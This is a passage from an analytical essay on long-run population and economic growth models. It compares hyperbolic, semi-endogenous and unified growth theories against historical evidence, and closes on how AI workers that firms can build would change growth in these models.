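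Critics also object that the world wasn't one society before 1492, so its total population shouldn't follow any law. Korotayev answers in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* that most people already lived within reach of the same innovations. Wheat, cattle and later iron-working spread across Eurasia and North Africa, and places outside this network, such as Tasmania with its 4,000 or so people, hardly affected the total. The archaeological evidence for that spread is strong. Korotayev also treats hyperbolic growth before the year 1 as evidence of a connected world, but the population figures are too poor to establish that growth was hyperbolic then.

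### Infinity as a sign of change

In a 2001 paper on population and economic data, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted equations that reach infinity at a finite date, which they put at about 2052, give or take ten years. They took the date as a sign that growth would change abruptly to a new regime, not that anything would become infinite. They thought the change had probably begun, since population growth had peaked around 1970.

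Population data up to 2000 only loosely determine the date at which hyperbolic growth would reach infinity. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth* sets this date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and finds best values for 1/B of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. All three fits are decent because a later date can offset a smaller B.

Any equation that reaches infinity must fail before it gets there, so this part of their argument needs no data. The date only limits how late the equation can fail. Population left the hyperbolic path about eighty years before 2052, and we could not have told from the equation whether it would then level off, shrink or just grow more slowly.

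Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, apply similar reasoning to eight centuries of income per person in three countries. In their equation, income reaches infinity in 2023 for Sweden, 2026 for the United Kingdom and 2045 for France. British data ending in 1750 give a date close to the one from the full series, but the French and Swedish dates stabilize only with data up to about 1950. Sweden's date has passed without any explosion of income, and the equation can't show whether a change of regime is under way there.

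*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) argues that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous and disappears if population changes in separate steps, which is similar to Ord's argument about generation times. The paper derives the hyperbola by assuming that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people, which rises with the square of the population. This assumption gives the right equation but is doubtful, since people in a world of 8 billion don't each form eight times as many couples as people in a world of 1 billion.

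### Where the forecasts stand in 2026

The slowdown is now long enough to give a rough logistic ceiling. Population growth was about 2.1 percent in 1962, when there were 3.1 billion people, and is 0.83 percent at today's 8.3 billion. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at nearly 12 billion. Other forecasts differ mainly in what happens near the top:

| Forecast | Population in 2026 | Growth in 2026 | Later population |
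|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 8.3 billion | 0.83% | Peaks near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slowly |
| Kapitza, T = 2000, τ = 45 | 8.0 billion | 0.80% | 10.1 billion in 2085, rising toward 12 billion |
| *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* | 8.2 billion | 0.38% | Peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, falls to 5.8 billion by 2062 |

The forecast in the last row comes from a 2025 refit that rounds off the hyperbolic population curve itself instead of yearly growth. This guarantees a peak and then a decline that mirrors the rise. The curve closely matches the World Bank's total for 2023, but population is now growing more than twice as fast as the curve implies, so a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 already looks unlikely.

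The United Nations projects population from births and deaths by age and country. This is a better basis for projecting the next few decades, because many of the women who will have children in the 2040s are already alive. The projections can still be badly wrong. Marchetti and colleagues point out that in 1951 the United Nations expected between 2.98 and 3.64 billion people in 1980, and the actual number was 4.45 billion.

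None of these population ceilings implies a ceiling on output. If income per person keeps growing by 2 percent a year until 2085, world output will quadruple under the United Nations projection, while population rises by only a quarter. Kapitza left open whether development would stagnate or continue in some other form once population stopped growing. With a constant population, income per person grows at a steady rate in the world-system equations, but its growth rate falls toward zero in the semi-endogenous model. Even in that model, income never reaches a fixed maximum.

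## Fitting all of history without an explosion: unified growth theory

Kremer's model and the world-system models assume that birth rates fall. Unified growth theory tries to derive smaller families from the same equations that produce the long acceleration. In the best-known model, from *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997; final version 2000), parents choose both how many children to have and how much to educate them.

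### Why parents switch to smaller families

Let p be the adult population, h the skill of each worker and γ land's share of production. Income per worker is

y = h^(1−γ)·(A/p)^γ

Technology, A, acts like extra land here, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the fields.

Technology improves faster when there are more people and when they have more education, e:

growth rate of A = f(e, p)

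Even people without schooling invent a little, so this rate is never quite zero.

The new element is the demand for schooling, an idea Galor and Weil took from the economist Theodore Schultz. He argued that farmers' children can learn what they need by watching their parents as long as methods stay the same. When methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and the ability to judge new methods becomes valuable. In the model, parents therefore give their children no education until technological growth passes some threshold, and more education the faster technology grows beyond that. The parents' income doesn't affect this choice.

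Time limits the number of children. Suppose each child takes a share q of a parent's working time, plus a further share e for education. Then

children per parent = share of time spent on children / (q + e)

Poor parents must first earn a minimum income, c, and they spend the rest of their time, a share of 1 − c/y, on children. Better-off parents spend a constant share of their time, v, on children, so extra income no longer changes their family size.

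Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, set q at 15 percent and v at about 22.5 percent in these equations. Each child has only one parent in the model, so population is constant when each parent has one surviving child. Without schooling, this happens when income is 1.18 times the minimum. At 1.29 times the minimum, parents have 1.5 children each and population grows by 2 percent a year, since a generation lasts 20 years. The Malthusian feedback is therefore very strong, because income has to rise by only 10 percent to move population from no growth to 2 percent a year. But if education takes another 7.5 percent of a parent's time per child, 22.5 percent is just enough for one child, and population stops growing no matter how high income is.

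Galor and Weil divide history into three regimes. In the Malthusian regime, population is small, progress is slow and children get no schooling. Feedback between population and ideas gradually speeds up progress until it is fast enough that parents start educating their children. Education and progress then reinforce each other. In the Post-Malthusian regime, parents educate their children more but also have more of them, because rising income lets them spend more time on family. The Modern Growth regime begins when income stops affecting the time parents spend on children. Fertility then falls because each child's schooling takes up more of that time.

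European history roughly fits this sequence. According to Galor and Weil, population growth accounted for two thirds of output growth from 1500 to 1820, 40 percent from 1820 to 1870 and 20 percent from 1929 to 1990. But their equations don't produce rising income in the middle regime, because parents in the model take the whole gain as time with their children, which output figures leave out. Galor and Weil call this an artifact that would disappear if parents paid teachers, but rising income before fertility fell is one of the main facts a unified model has to explain.

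### Jones's version, with more people producing ideas

Charles Jones gave a different reason for smaller families in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). In his model, a higher wage lets people afford more children but also raises the pay they lose by caring for them. In simplified form, births above a basic minimum rise and fall with

(w − m)^κ / w

where w is the wage, m is subsistence and κ is a number below 1. Just above subsistence, a higher wage raises the top of the fraction proportionally more than the bottom, so births increase. If κ is one half, they peak at twice subsistence, and at eight times subsistence the expression is a third below its peak. Deaths also fall as consumption rises.

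The rest is a semi-endogenous model in which only a share of the population, i, produces ideas:

Ȧ = g·(i·p)^ψ·A^φ

This share rises when inventors receive a larger part of output, for example because property rights protect them better.

Jones's simulation of this economy from 25,000 BCE reproduced thousands of years of large population growth with almost no gain in living standards, followed by a steep rise in consumption per person in less than two centuries. Jones concluded that better enforcement of intellectual property rights was the most important single factor in the take-off, according to Mokyr and Voth (2009) in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*. The loop between people and ideas makes a take-off inevitable if B is above zero, but its date depends heavily on how many people invent.

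The simulated date of the industrial revolution depends heavily on the share of inventors. If ψ is 1 and B is 5/6, a Malthusian population growing at 0.1 percent a year would become infinite in 1,200 years. Raising the share of inventors from 1 to 5 percent makes growth five times as fast and shortens this to 240 years. Nobody recorded what share of output ancient inventors received, so a modeller can move the simulated industrial revolution by centuries without contradicting any evidence. I think the simulation is a good demonstration that the mechanism could work, but weak evidence about why growth took off when it did.

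### What happened when Lagerlöf simulated Galor and Weil

Lagerlöf's simulation also passes through the three regimes. Population and technology growth rise together, then population growth falls while technology growth settles at a high rate. Much of this came from how he chose the parameters. He set three of the five that matter so that the model would produce modern income growth of 2.4 percent a year, a constant modern population and education spending of 7.5 percent of output. He took the other two from other research.

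He also chose the date of the take-off by starting the population at one twentieth of the size at which schooling begins, which gives about 30 generations, or 600 years, of stagnation. A smaller starting population would have lengthened it. The simulation therefore tests whether one set of equations can connect a Malthusian past to a modern economy, and shows what the path between them looks like.

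That path includes unexpected population cycles. Fertility responds so strongly to income that population repeatedly outgrows the land and then falls back. The cycles fade as the economy modernizes, and Lagerlöf compares them to the large swings in Europe's early population growth. They depend on how much of a parent's time each child takes. Below about 13.5 percent, one of the crashes wipes out the population, and above about 29 percent the cycles essentially disappear.

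Letting adults live longer causes a bigger problem for the model. In the basic version, all adults die after one generation. When Lagerlöf gave them a 75 percent chance of surviving into each further generation, population growth stayed flat for over ten generations before it fell. This made the rise and fall in population growth, one of the main patterns the model was meant to explain, much harder to see.

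Foreman-Peck and Zhou (2020), in *Fertility versus productivity*, also object to the timing. They place the start of the slowdown in Lagerlöf's simulation at the equivalent of 1870 and the end of population growth at 1970, which doesn't match the data. Their own model, fitted to English records, includes several stages of life with different death rates, and its escape from stagnation begins with the Black Death. In their account, plagues killed more of the people who were unwilling to have fewer, better-educated children, and the survivors passed on their preferences. The model fits a wide range of English data, but it depends on a change in preferences that nobody observed directly.

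### The same loop as in the explosive models

Before schooling begins, Lagerlöf's equation for technology reduces to

growth rate of A = constant × p

This is Kremer's equation with ψ and φ both equal to 1. Population doesn't quite keep pace with technology, because rapid change also makes workers' skills obsolete. Leaving out the cycles, the scale exponent over the twentyfold rise in population is roughly 0.7, between Roodman's 0.55 and Kremer's 1.03. In Jones's model, Malthusian growth accelerates under the same condition as in Kremer's. Nobody could reliably tell these models from an explosive one by how well they fit world data ending in 1870.

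The models make different predictions about what happens when fertility falls. An unconditional explosive model, in which growth depends only on the size of the economy, predicts that the twentieth-century acceleration should have continued. Galor, Weil and Jones predict that it stops once richer people no longer have more children. Slow growth since 1900 is therefore strong evidence against unconditional explosion, but not against the feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. Birth records show, independently of any output figures, that rising incomes stopped leading to more children, so this explanation was not simply invented to save the theory.

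Falling fertility can't explain the steady growth on its own, because world population has risen about fivefold since 1900 without a matching rise in the pace of progress. Jones avoids this problem with a φ below 1, and Lagerlöf by assuming that extra people stop speeding up progress once population reaches about 1.6 times the size at which schooling begins.

Galor and Weil's original equations make no firm prediction about modern population growth. If population keeps growing, technological progress keeps speeding up. Galor and Weil note that replacing their technology equation with one like Jones's gives a stable modern regime in which population and technology grow at constant rates. In that version, slower population growth would slow progress, make education less valuable and cause fertility to recover somewhat.

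The timing also fits less well for the world than for Europe, because world population growth kept rising until 1963. Galor and Weil say that their model doesn't fully apply to countries developing today, because those countries can import technology and medicine. The world totals used to fit explosive models therefore mix regions on both sides of the transition. The demographic explanation is most convincing for the rich countries that did most of the research.

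The slowdown also doesn't show that the loop existed. Foreman-Peck and Zhou's unified model can fit the history of one country, England, without any effect of population on technology. They leave that effect out, citing work by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills that found no sign of it in English data. That finding is only moderate evidence against the loop, since English inventors could borrow ideas from abroad.

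Galor and Weil also point out that if education becomes more valuable as the *level* of technology rises, even a constant population will eventually start educating its children and take off. *Technological Change and Inequality in the Very Long Run* (Madsen and Strulik, 2020) makes this assumption, though it also lets population speed up progress to a limited extent. Its simpler equations produce the same three regimes.

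### How much the theory would have predicted

Producing these regimes is a weak test, because unified growth models have them by definition. Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, defines these models as those with a regime of stagnation, a regime of sustained growth and a transition that arises inside the model. Le Fur also shows that in 1956 Robert Solow sketched a population curve that could produce both stagnation and growth, and that in 1964 Sho-Chieh Tsiang described almost the same three stages. Later economists added an account of why fertility falls.

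That account leaves modellers a lot of freedom in choosing functions. Galor and Weil specified the general shape of their functions, such as education rising with the pace of change, but not the functions themselves. Lagerlöf had to invent them, and writes, “This is hard to come up with, but the following works”. His formula for skills usually violates one of Galor and Weil's assumptions, but parents in his model still respond to faster progress by educating their children more. This suggests that the qualitative story doesn't depend on one exact formula, although the dates and sizes of the changes do.

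In Madsen and Strulik's version, the size of the fertility decline depends only on parents' preferences. Once technology is very advanced, fertility has fallen by a fraction equal to the weight parents give to each child's skills divided by the weight they give to the number of children. If they give number twice the weight of skills, fertility halves. The two weights can't be measured separately until parents start paying for education, because before then we only observe how many children they have.

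An economist in 1800 with Lagerlöf's equations and perfect population figures could have predicted that fertility would eventually fall, which a purely explosive model never predicts. But the economist couldn't have worked out from the figures when it would fall, or how far. If schooling had levelled off at 3 percent of a parent's time per child instead of 7.5, each parent would have had 1.25 children, and population would have kept growing at 1.1 percent a year. The two cases look the same until schooling begins. Estimating a logistic ceiling involves the same difficulty, although in Lagerlöf's model school records might give some warning.

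### Did events come in the predicted order?

England comes close to the sequence Galor and Weil describe. In their figures, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Fertility peaked in 1871, after industrialization was well under way. In Germany it peaked in 1875, although Germany was considerably poorer. The similar dates favour the view that fertility falls in response to the pace of change over the view that it falls at a particular income. But two countries are too few to settle the question, and the spread of ideas about family size across borders could also help explain the timing.

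France fits less well, since its birth rate began to fall before it industrialized. Galor (2012) notes in *Fertility and Growth* that France was also an exception to the usual pattern, in which mortality fell before fertility. In Denmark, higher living standards still raised fertility at the end of the nineteenth century. *A Perfect Storm* (2024) studies a Danish region where a storm opened a new sea channel in 1825, and estimates that better access to trade raised fertility there by 11.6 percent by 1901.

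The broadest test, *Testing Unified Growth Theory* (2023), covers 21 rich countries from 1750 to 2000. It measures technological progress by patents, research spending and investment in equipment, among other things. It finds that faster progress raised education and lowered fertility, after allowing for income growth, mortality and the gap between men's and women's wages. It also uses school and child-labor laws, and foreign patents weighted by genetic distance, to address the possibility that education caused the progress. The results support the second half of Galor and Weil's mechanism quite well, but the paper doesn't test the first half, in which a larger population causes the progress.

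*Unified Growth Theory* (Galor, 2025) also applies the theory to inequality between nations. *The History Augmented Solow Model* (Dalgaard and Strulik, 2010) finds that the date of a country's fertility decline, combined with its investment rates, predicts its present-day income well. Unified growth theory implies this result, but so would almost any account in which the same conditions made a country rich and led it to reduce its birth rate early.

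Other evidence fits poorly with the education mechanism. The extra pay for skilled workers in England fell during the Industrial Revolution, when the theory predicts that education should have become more valuable. The supply of skilled workers may have grown faster than demand, but that explanation needs evidence. The Adam Smith Institute's *There's no tradeoff between 'quality' and quantity of kids* summarizes work by the historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins, who found little sign that English children from large families did worse before 1880. Foreman-Peck and Zhou cite a different study that did find a trade-off between the number of children in a family and how well they did.

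Mokyr and Voth raise the most serious historical objections to the population mechanism. Larger countries didn't grow faster. China's population rose from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850 without an industrial revolution, while Britain's population had barely grown in the half-century before 1750. They also doubt that a delayed response of births to income could have protected wage gains for hundreds of years.

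These cases don't refute the loop if ideas spread between countries, as Kremer assumed. But that defence makes it harder to explain why the take-off began in Britain. Growth theorists and historians disagree about whether the models describe the world or particular countries, which Broadberry (2011) identifies as one of the main tensions between them. Mokyr and Voth also describe Justin Lin's suggestion that population matters when people discover things by chance while working, but much less once progress depends on science and experiment. If so, ψ fell over time, and a model with a constant research equation is wrong about either the past or the present.

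### Why a hyperbola can't rule out a take-off

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, rejects unified growth theory altogether. He plots 1 divided by population, which gives a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. He sees no sharp bend around the Industrial Revolution, so he concludes that there was never a take-off for the theory to explain.

He is right that population shows no obvious break at that time. In Kremer's figures, 1 divided by population in billions falls close to a straight line, from 1.64 in 1700 to 1.11 in 1800 and 0.62 in 1900. But the take-off that most needs explaining is in income per person, and Nielsen's paper fits only population. Population can grow 0.5 percent a year while output grows 0.5 percent, which leaves income per person unchanged, or 2 percent, which doubles it in less than 50 years. Galor and Weil's model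 also predicts that population growth accelerates before fertility falls, so finding that acceleration is hardly evidence against the model.

Different mechanisms can produce the same growth rate, so Nielsen is wrong to infer an unchanged mechanism from an unchanged line. His fit also needs three lines with breaks between them. The first reaches infinite population in 103 BCE, so it had to fail by then, and his fitted growth rate drops from 0.25 percent a year in 500 BCE to 0.07 percent in 500 CE. He calls the data since the year 1 exceptionally good because published estimates agree, but many of those estimates share sources.

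### If the number of workers followed output again

In Galor and Weil's model, parents' time is what stops the acceleration. Faster progress makes them spend more time on each child, so they have fewer. Suppose instead that labor became accumulable again, with output paying for new workers at a constant cost and without this trade-off. (Whether AI could supply such workers is a separate question.) The models disagree about what would happen next:

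| Model | Do more workers speed up progress? | Growth if the number of workers follows output |
|---|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Yes, by an unspecified amount | Accelerates, though how far depends on the function chosen |
| Jones (2001) | Yes | Explodes if B is above zero |
| Lagerlöf | Yes, up to a limit | Rises to about 6 percent a year |
| Madsen and Strulik | Yes, up to a limit | Rises to a limit |
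| Foreman-Peck and Zhou | No | No acceleration from this loop |

The 6 percent in Lagerlöf's row is for the case where the new workers are as well educated as modern ones. Technology can then grow by at most 236 percent per generation, or about 6 percent a year. The number of workers and total output would grow equally fast, while income per worker stayed constant. If he did not cap the effect of population, the same equations would make growth proportional to the number of workers, and growth would accelerate without limit.

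Lagerlöf chose that limit to match modern growth, and no historical observation shows where the benefit of extra inventors ends. A unified model's forecast of steady growth therefore depends on human fertility staying low as people get richer, and on human births remaining the only source of new workers. If new workers could come from another source, we can't tell from the historical record whether the growth rate would level off at 6 percent or keep rising.

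## Looking for evidence outside the world totals

Several models can fit the single history of world population and output. Comparing places adds information if they differed in some factor whose effects the models predict differently.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BCE the ice sheets melted, and the rising sea flooded the land bridges between continents. This nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats the flooding as a natural experiment. If every region began with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions began with more people. Models in which people produce ideas predict that those regions would then pull ahead. If technology instead improves at the same rate everywhere, regardless of population, land area should make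 no difference.

By 1500, technology ranked in the same order as land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and fire-making. Radiocarbon dates suggest that the last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

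Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance 1 time in 24, or 1 time in 120 if Flinders Island counts as a fifth. The ranking by population density is less certain, because Tasmania's density may have been higher or lower than Australia's. If we accept either order for those two, the chances become 1 in 12 and 1 in 60. Kremer argues that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania probably had fewer people per area of good land than Australia did.

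These odds are evidence against luck, but not against geography. A large landmass tends to have more kinds of plants and animals, so its people are more likely to find some worth farming. The geographer Jared Diamond argues that farming began where the most useful wild species lived, and that an early start made writing, science and organised states possible. With only five regions, we can't separate the effect of more species from the effect of more people.

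Tasmania is the hardest case to explain by differences in wild species, because the tools it lacked had nothing to do with crops. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. Diamond himself blamed their small population, which Kremer puts at between 1,200 and 5,000 people. This is good evidence that a tiny population struggles to keep its skills, but weak evidence about whether 200 million people invent twice as fast as 100 million.

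Kremer adds two less isolated cases, Britain and Japan. The sea cut Britain off around 5500 BCE, and immigrants from the continent brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. Britain's lag behind the continent fits his model, though it shows the value of contact as much as the value of a large population.

### How large the gaps should have been

Regional densities can also separate two exponents that the world series can't. Let T be a region's land area and d its population density. The number of potential inventors is T·d, but under Malthusian feedback the level of technology depends only on d. Putting both into Kremer's general research equation gives

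growth rate of population = constant × T^ψ × d^B

The world's land area, T, is constant, so we can learn only B from a world series. T varies across regions, and its effect depends on ψ. If ψ were zero, as in the people-free model, land area would drop out and every region would have reached the same density.

In both calculations in the next table, each region starts in 10,000 BCE with 0.031 people per square kilometre. Both set the constant to match the Old World in 1500. The first is Kremer's, with ψ and B both equal to 1. The second uses Roodman's B of 0.55 and sets ψ to match the Americas.

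| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Predicted, ψ = 1 and B = 1 | Predicted, ψ = 0.3 and B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.038 |

Kremer's version predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. It also requires growth to respond to population about six times as strongly as in his world regressions. He can close part of the gap by starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

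The second version fits the Americas but predicts a population density for Australia that is more than three times too high. With B at 0.55, no single ψ fits both regions. Differences in soil, climate and wild species could easily explain the mismatch. Kremer's figure for the Americas is also at the low end of published estimates, and a higher one would lower ψ further without changing the ranking. The regions are moderate evidence that more people produced more ideas, but we can't use them to work out how many more.

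### Denser countries, but not richer ones

Countries within the Old World could borrow technology from one another, so comparing them is a poor test of whether larger populations invent more. But the comparison can test the other half of the loop, in which better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) looked for this pattern in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

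Their main proxy for technology was the time since most people in a country's present territory took up farming. They measured land productivity from the share of arable land and an index of soil and climate. Their regressions also controlled for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and differences between continents.

Across 147 countries, 1 percent more time since the start of farming was associated with 1.09 percent higher population density in 1500. For an average country, starting farming 500 years earlier corresponded to about half a person more per square kilometre, compared with an average density of six. Income estimates exist for far fewer countries, so the next table compares density and income within the same small groups of countries. It shows the percentage effect of a 1 percent increase in each factor, with standard errors in brackets.

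| Year | Countries | Time since farming: density | Time since farming: income | Land productivity: density | Land productivity: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 (0.48) | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.68 (0.26) | 0.00 (0.03) |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 (0.36) | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.36 (0.11) | −0.02 (0.03) |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 (0.59) | 0.16 (0.14) | 0.58 (0.16) | 0.04 (0.03) |

In 1500, countries that had farmed for twice as long had about 2.5 times the population density and 12 percent more income per person. The income difference isn't statistically different from zero, but with so few countries it could be as large as a third. Most of the gain therefore went into larger populations, though living standards may also have risen somewhat.

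Some unmeasured advantage might have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor predicted the date of farming from the number of domesticable wild species that lived nearby in prehistory. The effect on density in 1500 then rose to 2.08 percent, in the 96 countries with the necessary data. This method assumes that the species affected density in 1500 only through the date when farming began. The assumption is reasonable where crops had long since spread between regions, but less so in the Americas, where farmers still depended on American species.

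Data quality is a bigger worry. The densities come from McEvedy and Jones, whose figures partly assume the Malthusian link being tested. *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology* gives the example of Mexico in 1500, where McEvedy and Jones allowed no more than 5 million people. The incomes come from Maddison, and if he assumed that poor countries all lived near subsistence, his figures would show no effect of technology even if there was one. When Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries with identical income figures, the effect of early farming on income in the year 1000 rose from 0.07 to 0.12, still far below its effect on density.

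Even perfect data of this kind couldn't distinguish between the main growth models. Ashraf and Galor point out that Kremer's model, Hansen and Prescott's model with exogenous technology, and Galor and Weil's unified theory all imply the same prediction. That prediction requires only that higher income raises population growth and that land is fixed.

The effect of an early start on population density shrank over time, from 1.93 percent in the year 1 to 1.48 percent in 1000 and 1.09 percent in 1500. Ashraf and Galor attribute this to diminishing returns to the head start. If countries had invented separately and their growth had accelerated, the early starters should have pulled further ahead. Late starters probably borrowed from them, which supports Kremer's decision to treat most of the world as one pool of ideas.

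### Plague, wages and English productivity

Productivity is closer to what the models try to explain than population is, but wages alone don't reveal it. In a farming economy, wages can rise because methods improve or because fewer workers share the land. Bouscasse and colleagues separate the two causes in England with this equation:

log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log population

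The 0.70 comes from the Black Death, which struck in 1348. The plague cut the population suddenly, for reasons unrelated to farming methods, so the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s shows the effect of having fewer workers. The comparison leaves out the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. At 0.70, if population falls by a third and productivity doesn't change, wages should rise by 33 percent. If they rise by 40 percent instead, productivity must have risen by about 5 percent.

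From 1300 to 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which would have been impossible if productivity had grown much in between. After that, population and wages rose together, so productivity must have been growing.

The simplest version of the model gives a 60 percent chance that growth began before the English Civil War broke out in 1642, and 1600 is the most likely date. An older series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's original series, which he later corrected.

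The result doesn't exclude slow earlier growth. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade from 1200 to 1500, and Bouscasse and colleagues note that this lies within their margin of error. But the result does constrain models in which growth accelerates smoothly. Suppose England drew on a worldwide pool of ideas and its productivity growth was proportional to world population raised to the power B. The table works backward from the estimate for 1810–1860, using Kremer's population figures.

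| Period | Estimated growth per decade (95 percent range) | Smooth model, B = 1 | Smooth model, B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1590 | 0% (−1 to 1) | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% (1 to 4) | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% (3 to 8) | 5% (set to match) | 5% (set to match) |

At 1.8 percent a decade, English productivity would have risen by more than 80 percent between 1250 and 1590. Using the bottom of the range for 1810–1860 instead lowers the first figure for B = 1 to 1.1 percent, which is about the most the estimates allow. A break around 1600 therefore fits England better than smooth acceleration does.

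The evidence for a break is weaker than the table suggests, because Bouscasse and colleagues built two breaks into their model. They fixed one at 1810 and let the data place the other between 1550 and 1800, but they didn't fit a smoothly accelerating alternative. The 1810 break also depends on how they treat land. If land's importance in production never changed, productivity growth after 1810 was 16 percent a decade instead of 5. And because England could borrow ideas from elsewhere, growth could have started suddenly there even if world growth was smooth.

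They suggest several causes near the right date, including printing, wider literacy, the Reformation and overseas trade. Most of these involve contact and institutions as much as population size. We can't use the plague to test whether a smaller population invented less, because productivity was growing too slowly. If halving the population cut growth from 0.4 to 0.2 percent a decade, the change would be smaller than the margin of error of one percentage point.

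The Malthusian feedback was also slow in the English data. Doubling real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. The main version of the estimates is even consistent with no response. By contrast, in Lagerlöf's simulation of unified growth theory, a 10 percent rise in income adds 2 percentage points a *year* to population growth.

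Even a response this slow can produce dense but poor countries over several thousand years, as in Ashraf and Galor's results. It is also compatible with Kremer's assumption that population adjusts instantly, as long as growth is very slow. With the stronger of the English estimates, population growth of 0.6 percent a decade requires income only 7 percent above the level at which population is constant. Growth of 5 percent a decade requires income about 74 percent above that level, and Kremer's assumption no longer works.

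### More researchers, steady growth

Data from the modern economy can distinguish between models that all predict acceleration under Malthusian conditions. If φ and ψ are both 1, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. American research input rose 23-fold after the 1930s, so productivity growth of 1 percent a year should have risen to 23 percent. With ψ at one half, productivity growth should still have risen almost fivefold. Instead, it fell somewhat, and income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

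A defender of φ = 1 could say that research spread across ever more products, so the effort on each stayed about the same. Computer chips are a useful check because they are a single product line. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

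Kremer had listed other ways to reconcile φ = 1 with steady growth after the Second World War. The steadiness might be temporary, since growth had risen over the longer run. Economists might be measuring technology badly, or something other than invention might have become the main constraint on growth. Growth has not accelerated in the three decades since, so the idea that the steadiness is temporary is now much less convincing.

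A semi-endogenous model with φ below 1 predicts both acceleration in the Malthusian past and the contrast between research effort and growth, so the contrast isn't evidence against that acceleration. The contrast also doesn't show that research causes growth, because an exogenous model predicts steady growth however many researchers there are. Evidence for the semi-endogenous model over the exogenous one has to come from elsewhere, such as the isolated regions.

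### The evidence set against the models

The exogenous column assumes one constant rate of improvement everywhere, and the step-change column assumes the jumps have outside causes. Both columns include Malthusian feedback before the demographic transition. Logistic curves and Kapitza's equation describe population totals and make no prediction about most of these comparisons.

| Evidence | Exogenous | Step change | Semi-endogenous, φ below 1 | Fully endogenous, φ = 1 | Unified growth | Does it discriminate? |
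|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger isolated regions had better technology by 1500 | Against | No prediction | Fits | Fits | Fits | Moderately, against models where people don't affect invention; geography is a rival explanation |
| Tasmanians lost some of their tools | Against | No prediction | Fits if skills can be lost | Fits if skills can be lost | Fits if skills can be lost | Only for very small populations |
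| Countries with earlier farming and better land were denser, with little sign of higher income | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| English productivity was flat until about 1600, then grew | Against | Fits | Weakly against | Weakly against | Depends on the version | Somewhat, in favour of a break in England; not for the world |
| English population responded slowly to income | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against Lagerlöf's version | Only against very fast adjustment |
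| Research effort rose 23-fold while growth stayed steady | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against | Depends on the research equation | Strongly, against φ = 1 |

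## Whether the choice of model matters once AI can do the work of people

In semi-endogenous and unified growth models, acceleration ended because extra output no longer led to extra workers. If AI systems could do everything workers do, and firms could build them as they build machines, extra output could again lead to extra workers, in the form of AI systems. Some economists argue that disputes about past growth matter much less in that case, because even models without acceleration predict rapid growth.

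### Three models with workers that firms can build

Let K be the stock of machines, including the AI systems and robots that replace people, and assume at first that nothing else is scarce. Doubling K then doubles both the tools and the workers, so output doubles too:

Y = A·K

growth rate of K = saving rate × A − rate of wear

In the simplest exogenous model, technology stays fixed, and so does this growth rate. If a dollar of machines produces 75 cents of output a year, people save 20 percent of output, and machines wear out at 5 percent a year, then the economy grows by 10 percent a year. An ordinary economy with the same saving rate grows much more slowly, because the extra machines soon outnumber the people available to run them.

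If technology also improves by 1 percent a year for reasons outside the model, A rises and growth speeds up. The part of growth that comes from saving doubles about every 70 years but never becomes infinite.

In the third model, AI systems do the research as well, and a fixed share of output pays for them. It also makes sense to include something that nobody can build more of, with γ as its share of production:

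Y = A·K^(1−γ)

Ȧ = g·Y^ψ·A^φ

This has the same form as Roodman's two-input economy, with AI workers now counted in K. Better technology pays for more machines, and these pay for more research. Growth speeds up if this loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires

ψ > γ(1−φ)

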